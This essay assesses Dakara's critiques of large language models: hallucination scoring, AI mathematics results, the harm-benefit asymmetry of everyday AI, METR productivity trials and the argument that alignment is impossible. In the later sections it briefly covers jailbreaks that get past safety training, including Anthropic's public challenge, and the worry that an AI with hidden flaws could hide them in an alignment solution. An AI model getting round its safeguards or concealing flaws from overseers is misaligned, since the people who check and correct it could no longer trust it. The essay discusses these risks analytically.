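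Unlike Dakara, Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem's persistence after further training to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a model that is only 10% sure should guess, because guessing can only raise its score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. For a model that is 50% sure, guessing then has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 point, so it does better to abstain.

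A comparison OpenAI published with the paper shows how much difference this can make. On a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The newer model answered no more questions correctly but made about a third as many errors. This contradicts the 2024 essay's claim that models have no idea what they don't know. But the newer model's answers were still wrong slightly more often than right, so it was poor at detecting when it would be wrong.

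In the more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when the researchers required a correct answer on every repeat and every close variant of a question. This is a good score for a test built from models' weak points, but the best models were still unreliable on about one easy question in seven. So 13years's conclusion that a human has to review work that must always succeed still looks sensible.

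### New results in mathematics

Dakara's boldest prediction in the April 2025 essay was that LLM architectures "will not be producing groundbreaking novel theories in science and technology". Dakara had already written in the 2024 essay that LLMs cannot invent new concepts or make discoveries. When the commenter x187463 suggested that a pattern matcher might find a relationship in existing knowledge that nobody had considered, 13years accepted that discoveries could happen by "random chance" but expected LLMs to contribute roughly what search engines do.

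In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which no smooth matching exists. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A search engine could not have found this result because nobody had written it down before.

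It wasn't an isolated success either. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved. In the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, 32 were resolved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. djbinder also looked at whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might be a matter of searching through many candidates. There is no sign of this, since counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

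These results refute the claim that such systems can't make discoveries, and the fallback claim that they do so only by chance. They also remove the main support for "no progress" as a claim about what AI can do. A defender could insist that a theorem isn't a *theory* and that AI has yet to produce anything like general relativity, but that is a much narrower prediction than the one in the 2024 essay. A defender could also reply that the models of late 2026, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, are no longer the architectures Dakara had in mind. That would mean something important has changed since April 2025, the kind of change that, according to the title, had not happened yet.

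Dakara could still call all of this pattern matching, as x187463's suggestion allows. But they would then have to accept that pattern matching can lead to major discoveries, and could no longer conclude that a lack of understanding limits discovery.

Dakara's best remaining defence is that an unreliable system can do superb mathematics when its answers can be checked, yet remain a poor choice for drafting a contract or planning a merger, where a mistake may not show up for months. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. With 500 independent attempts and a program that rejects every faulty proof, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Without the checker, the user gets 500 answers, of which about five are right. Checkable answers also make reinforcement learning much easier, because the training program can identify which answers to reward.

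The *Remote Labor Index* is some evidence against this defence, because performance on freelance design projects rose steeply even though no proof checker can grade such work. But people judged those projects after the agents had finished, and Dakara's defenders say LLMs will always need that kind of review.

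## The critique of AI optimism, AI doom and everyday AI

If people always have to review a language model's work, it matters whether they do. Dakara's case against everyday AI is mostly about people who skip the review, either because they trust the output or because they don't care whether it is right.

"The Hallucination Machine" calls AI a "false oracle". The October 2025 essay "I Could Have Lived Without AI" also discusses misplaced trust in AI. When that essay was discussed on frontpage, the commenter Terr_ quoted a passage in which Dakara asks whether the hallucinations that matter are those of people, who imagine that AI is "intelligent, conscious, creative, or even competent at what it does".

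Terr_ agreed, and compared the mistake to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. A chatbot can produce Count Dracula's dialogue in the same way it produces a helpful assistant's, but nobody concludes that the computer contains a vampire. This is a good argument that fluent conversation is poor evidence of a mind. It doesn't bear on the last item in Dakara's list, because a chatbot playing Dracula may still give verifiably correct answers to arithmetic problems.

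"The Uniqueness of Mass Replication", another essay, criticizes mass production, which makes misplaced trust more harmful. Human advisers make different mistakes, so a second opinion often catches an error in the first. But millions of people who consult the same model may all get the same wrong answer, and asking it again may not help.

### The asymmetry between harm and benefit

In a summary of the October essay, teunlao writes that spammers never check AI output while honest users must, and concludes that harm therefore grows without limit but benefit hits a "human bandwidth ceiling".

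A programmer who works eight hours a day and needs ten minutes to check each piece of AI-written code can approve at most 48 pieces a day. A spammer who sends 10,000 AI-written messages and fools one recipient in a thousand gets ten victims without reading any of them. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the spammer can send 100,000 messages and fool a hundred people, but the programmer can still approve only 48 pieces of code.

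A ceiling on the benefit doesn't make the benefit small, though. Let *m* be the time a job takes by hand, *c* the time needed to check the AI's attempt, and *p* the probability that the attempt is right. Someone who redoes the failures by hand spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*m* on average, ignoring the time it takes to write the request. This is less than *m* whenever

*c* < *pm*.

If an AI gets an hour-long job right 80% of the time, using it saves time if checking its work takes less than 48 minutes. A complicated spreadsheet might take longer than that to check, while a form letter takes seconds.

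Dakara's own experience with LLMs is consistent with this. They have described using them to process documents without getting reliable results. Their best remedy is to ask for direct citations, which makes hallucinations quicker to find but doesn't prevent them, so it lowers *c* without raising *p*.

teunlao accepted the asymmetry but disagreed about everyday use. The essay compares AI to a slot machine, and teunlao thought this worked for coding and broke down everywhere else. They used AI for boilerplate code, for sorting support tickets and for email templates, and found it "mildly useful sometimes". These are jobs where a mistake is cheap and easy to see, so the result is what the inequality predicts. teunlao also pointed out that a calculator gives garbage to anyone who types a 7 instead of a 4. This comparison is weaker, because an LLM can get the answer wrong even when the user has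 typed everything correctly.

The other half of the argument, that harm has no limit, is overstated. Spam filters also work without anyone reading each message, and a filter that blocks 99% of spam forces the spammer to send a hundred times as much to reach the same number of victims. Honest users can automate some of their checks too, as programmers do with software tests. The asymmetry is real where only a person can judge the result, which includes a lot of ordinary office work, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI.

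### The METR trial

The October essay supports its doubts about productivity with a trial by METR, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025). They recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

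Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they believed AI had given them a 20% speed-up, which is the figure teunlao mentions.

This gap between belief and measurement is the best evidence for Dakara's point about misplaced trust. The programmers were experts working on code they knew well, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. The trial gives less support to the argument about checking. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions but spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which is too little to explain the whole slowdown.

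METR warned against applying the result to most programmers or to future tools, and its later data suggest a speedup instead. In a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025 and reported on in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

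Neither estimate rules out zero effect. However, METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. Some declined to take part at all. METR concluded AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but its data could not show by how much.

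The October essay used the best evidence of its time, but that evidence shows a slowdown only with the tools of early 2025. The finding that people misjudge their own speed has held up better, since no later result contradicts it. It is also a reason to distrust programmers' claims that they can't work without AI, at least as a measure of how much time it saves them.

### Whether alignment is impossible

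In "AI Alignment: Why Solving It Is Impossible", Dakara turns from present-day tools to machines more capable than people. The version of the argument that drew the most detailed reply appeared on an online forum. Its points match those in the essay that Dakara recommends there as their own. The recommendation comes from an account whose profile mentions Mind Prison and whose owner claims to have written the *Gilligan's Island* test.

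Dakara's first claim is that alignment has no falsifiable definition, so nobody could prove that they had achieved it, and there are no criteria to test a system against. The second is that the things people demand of an aligned AI contradict each other or the circumstances in which they have to be met:

- It must follow humanity's values, but those values are vague and conflict with each other.
- It must be predictable, but intelligence is unpredictable.
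- People must solve alignment before AGI arrives, but they are racing to build AGI as fast as possible.
- It must be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, so that they can fix its behaviour. But it must also not be corrigible, so that nobody can tamper with it.
- It must benefit everyone, but the people who build it decide who benefits.
- AI is supposed to help solve alignment, but nobody has a way to verify its solution.

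Dakara concludes that people would have to prove they had thought of everything before turning on a machine built to think of things they cannot.

The reply came from Seth Herd, an alignment writer who identifies himself by linking to one of his own posts. Herd agrees that nobody can align an AI with all the values of every human, and says this is why nobody proposes it. He roughly defines good-enough alignment as a superintelligent AI helping to create a future that most current and future people think is pretty good, ideally better than they would have managed without it.

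Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI set a low bar for solving alignment. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, says he is not asking for perfect or provable alignment. In the version published by MIRI, the institute he co-founded, he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He adds that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* has a more demanding definition, which requires people to handle the problem without losing most of the benefits of superintelligent AI, and to be able to get a significant part of those benefits from such systems.

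These definitions answer the claim that nobody can say what success would be, but they don't fully answer the claim about testing. "There are survivors" is falsifiable only after the system is turned on, and a developer needs to know beforehand. Herd expects people to keep inventing tests and then to go ahead on roughly estimated odds, as they always have. He admits that this is a problem. Engineers have usually been able to learn from failures such as collapsed bridges, but they couldn't learn from the first serious AI failure if nobody survived it.

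"Good enough" may also turn out to be a very strict standard. Suppose a system makes a million important decisions and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic error on each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Good-enough alignment could allow any number of small mistakes, but it would have to make this sort of error far rarer.

Several of the supposed contradictions aren't real. We can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict the champion's moves. Herd makes essentially the same argument about intelligent systems, saying that if their goals are close enough to ours, we can expect to like the outcome without foreseeing the details. Corrigibility isn't contradictory either, because a system can accept correction from some people and not others, just as a door can open for its owner and stay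 shut for a burglar. Herd had never heard anyone say that an AI must not be corrigible, and thought that a small group of well-intentioned people could hold a veto.

This leaves the question of who controls the AI. Herd says that decent builders would share the benefits, and that making sure decent people are in charge is "probably super important". Dakara, whose main concern is liberty, has good reason to find that unsatisfying. Herd also favours building AI that follows instructions over AI with good values of its own, because it is easier. Such an AI doesn't need a settled theory of human values, but it gives even more power to whoever issues the instructions.

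People's values conflict without AI too, and societies manage this through elections, courts and contracts, without making everyone agree. In the discussion that 13years started, ebiester remarked that humans are "extraordinarily hard to align". That is a fair reply to the claim that conflicting values make alignment meaningless. But these institutions work partly because no individual is much more capable than everyone else put together, and a superintelligent AI might be.

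Dakara's position has some support from mathematics. Hector Zenil and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, argue from the work of Gödel and Turing that full alignment between AI and humans is impossible for any system able to run arbitrary computations. Their reasoning is related to the proof that LLMs must sometimes hallucinate, and like that proof it gives no error rate. It therefore doesn't count against Herd's view, which never required perfect alignment. Zenil and colleagues themselves propose a form of good-enough alignment, in which many different AI agents keep each other in check so that no single one dominates.

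The alignment essay can look inconsistent with Dakara's claim that there has been no progress toward AGI, because Dakara worries in it about controlling "a machine whose entire purpose is to outsmart all of us". The two are consistent if the essay claims only that nobody could align AGI if someone built it. Dakara's remark that nobody yet knows how to build AGI fits this reading. Companies can also race toward AGI without making progress if their approach is wrong. But the conditional reading weakens the case for urgency, since someone who believes there has been no progress has less reason to insist that people must solve alignment now.

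### Optimists and doomers

Dakara's main objection to people who predict extinction is their use of P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Dakara calls it useless for understanding or policy, and says people now pressure each other to produce a figure and then treat it as a measurement. Dakara wants measurable criteria instead. This criticism of how people forecast disaster doesn't commit Dakara to thinking that disaster is unlikely.

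The complaint is reasonable. Suppose one person gives a p(doom) of 5% and another 50%. If no catastrophe happens, the outcome favours the first person by only 0.95 to 0.5, or about two to one. If one does happen, it favours the second by ten to one, but there may be nobody alive to compare the forecasts. Forecasts of nearer events, such as what a model will be able to do next year, are much easier to score. Still, governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and their decision implies a probability even if they refuse to name one. Dakara's standard also applies to the word "impossible" in their own title, which is a very confident forecast.

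Dakara's main argument against the optimists is that their safeguards won't work. For example, Dakara calls it circular to hope that AI will solve alignment for us, because an AI with hidden flaws could produce a solution that hides them. Herd partly agreed, calling the idea "a plan to make a plan". Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs, but alignment has no equivalent of proof-checking software.

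Dakara also criticises the safety training of existing models. Dakara says that every new LLM is "jailbroken within minutes", meaning that users find prompts that get around its rules, and argues that nobody can defend a system that people can attack with anything they can put into words. "Minutes" is too strong, because when Anthropic invited the public to attack one of its defences in February 2025, it took about five days for anyone to get through all eight levels. But four people did, so Dakara was right that a determined attacker could succeed.

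Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also reject both camps and take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. Like Dakara, they see a large gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and they expect the effects of AI to depend heavily on what people and organisations do with it. Unlike Dakara, they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

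Their position fits the evidence of 2026 better, because it can hold even if AI's recent achievements are important. It also makes more use of Dakara's warnings. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and propose reforming institutions to strengthen it. Someone worried about spam, manipulation and misplaced trust could support these reforms without deciding whether LLMs are intelligent.
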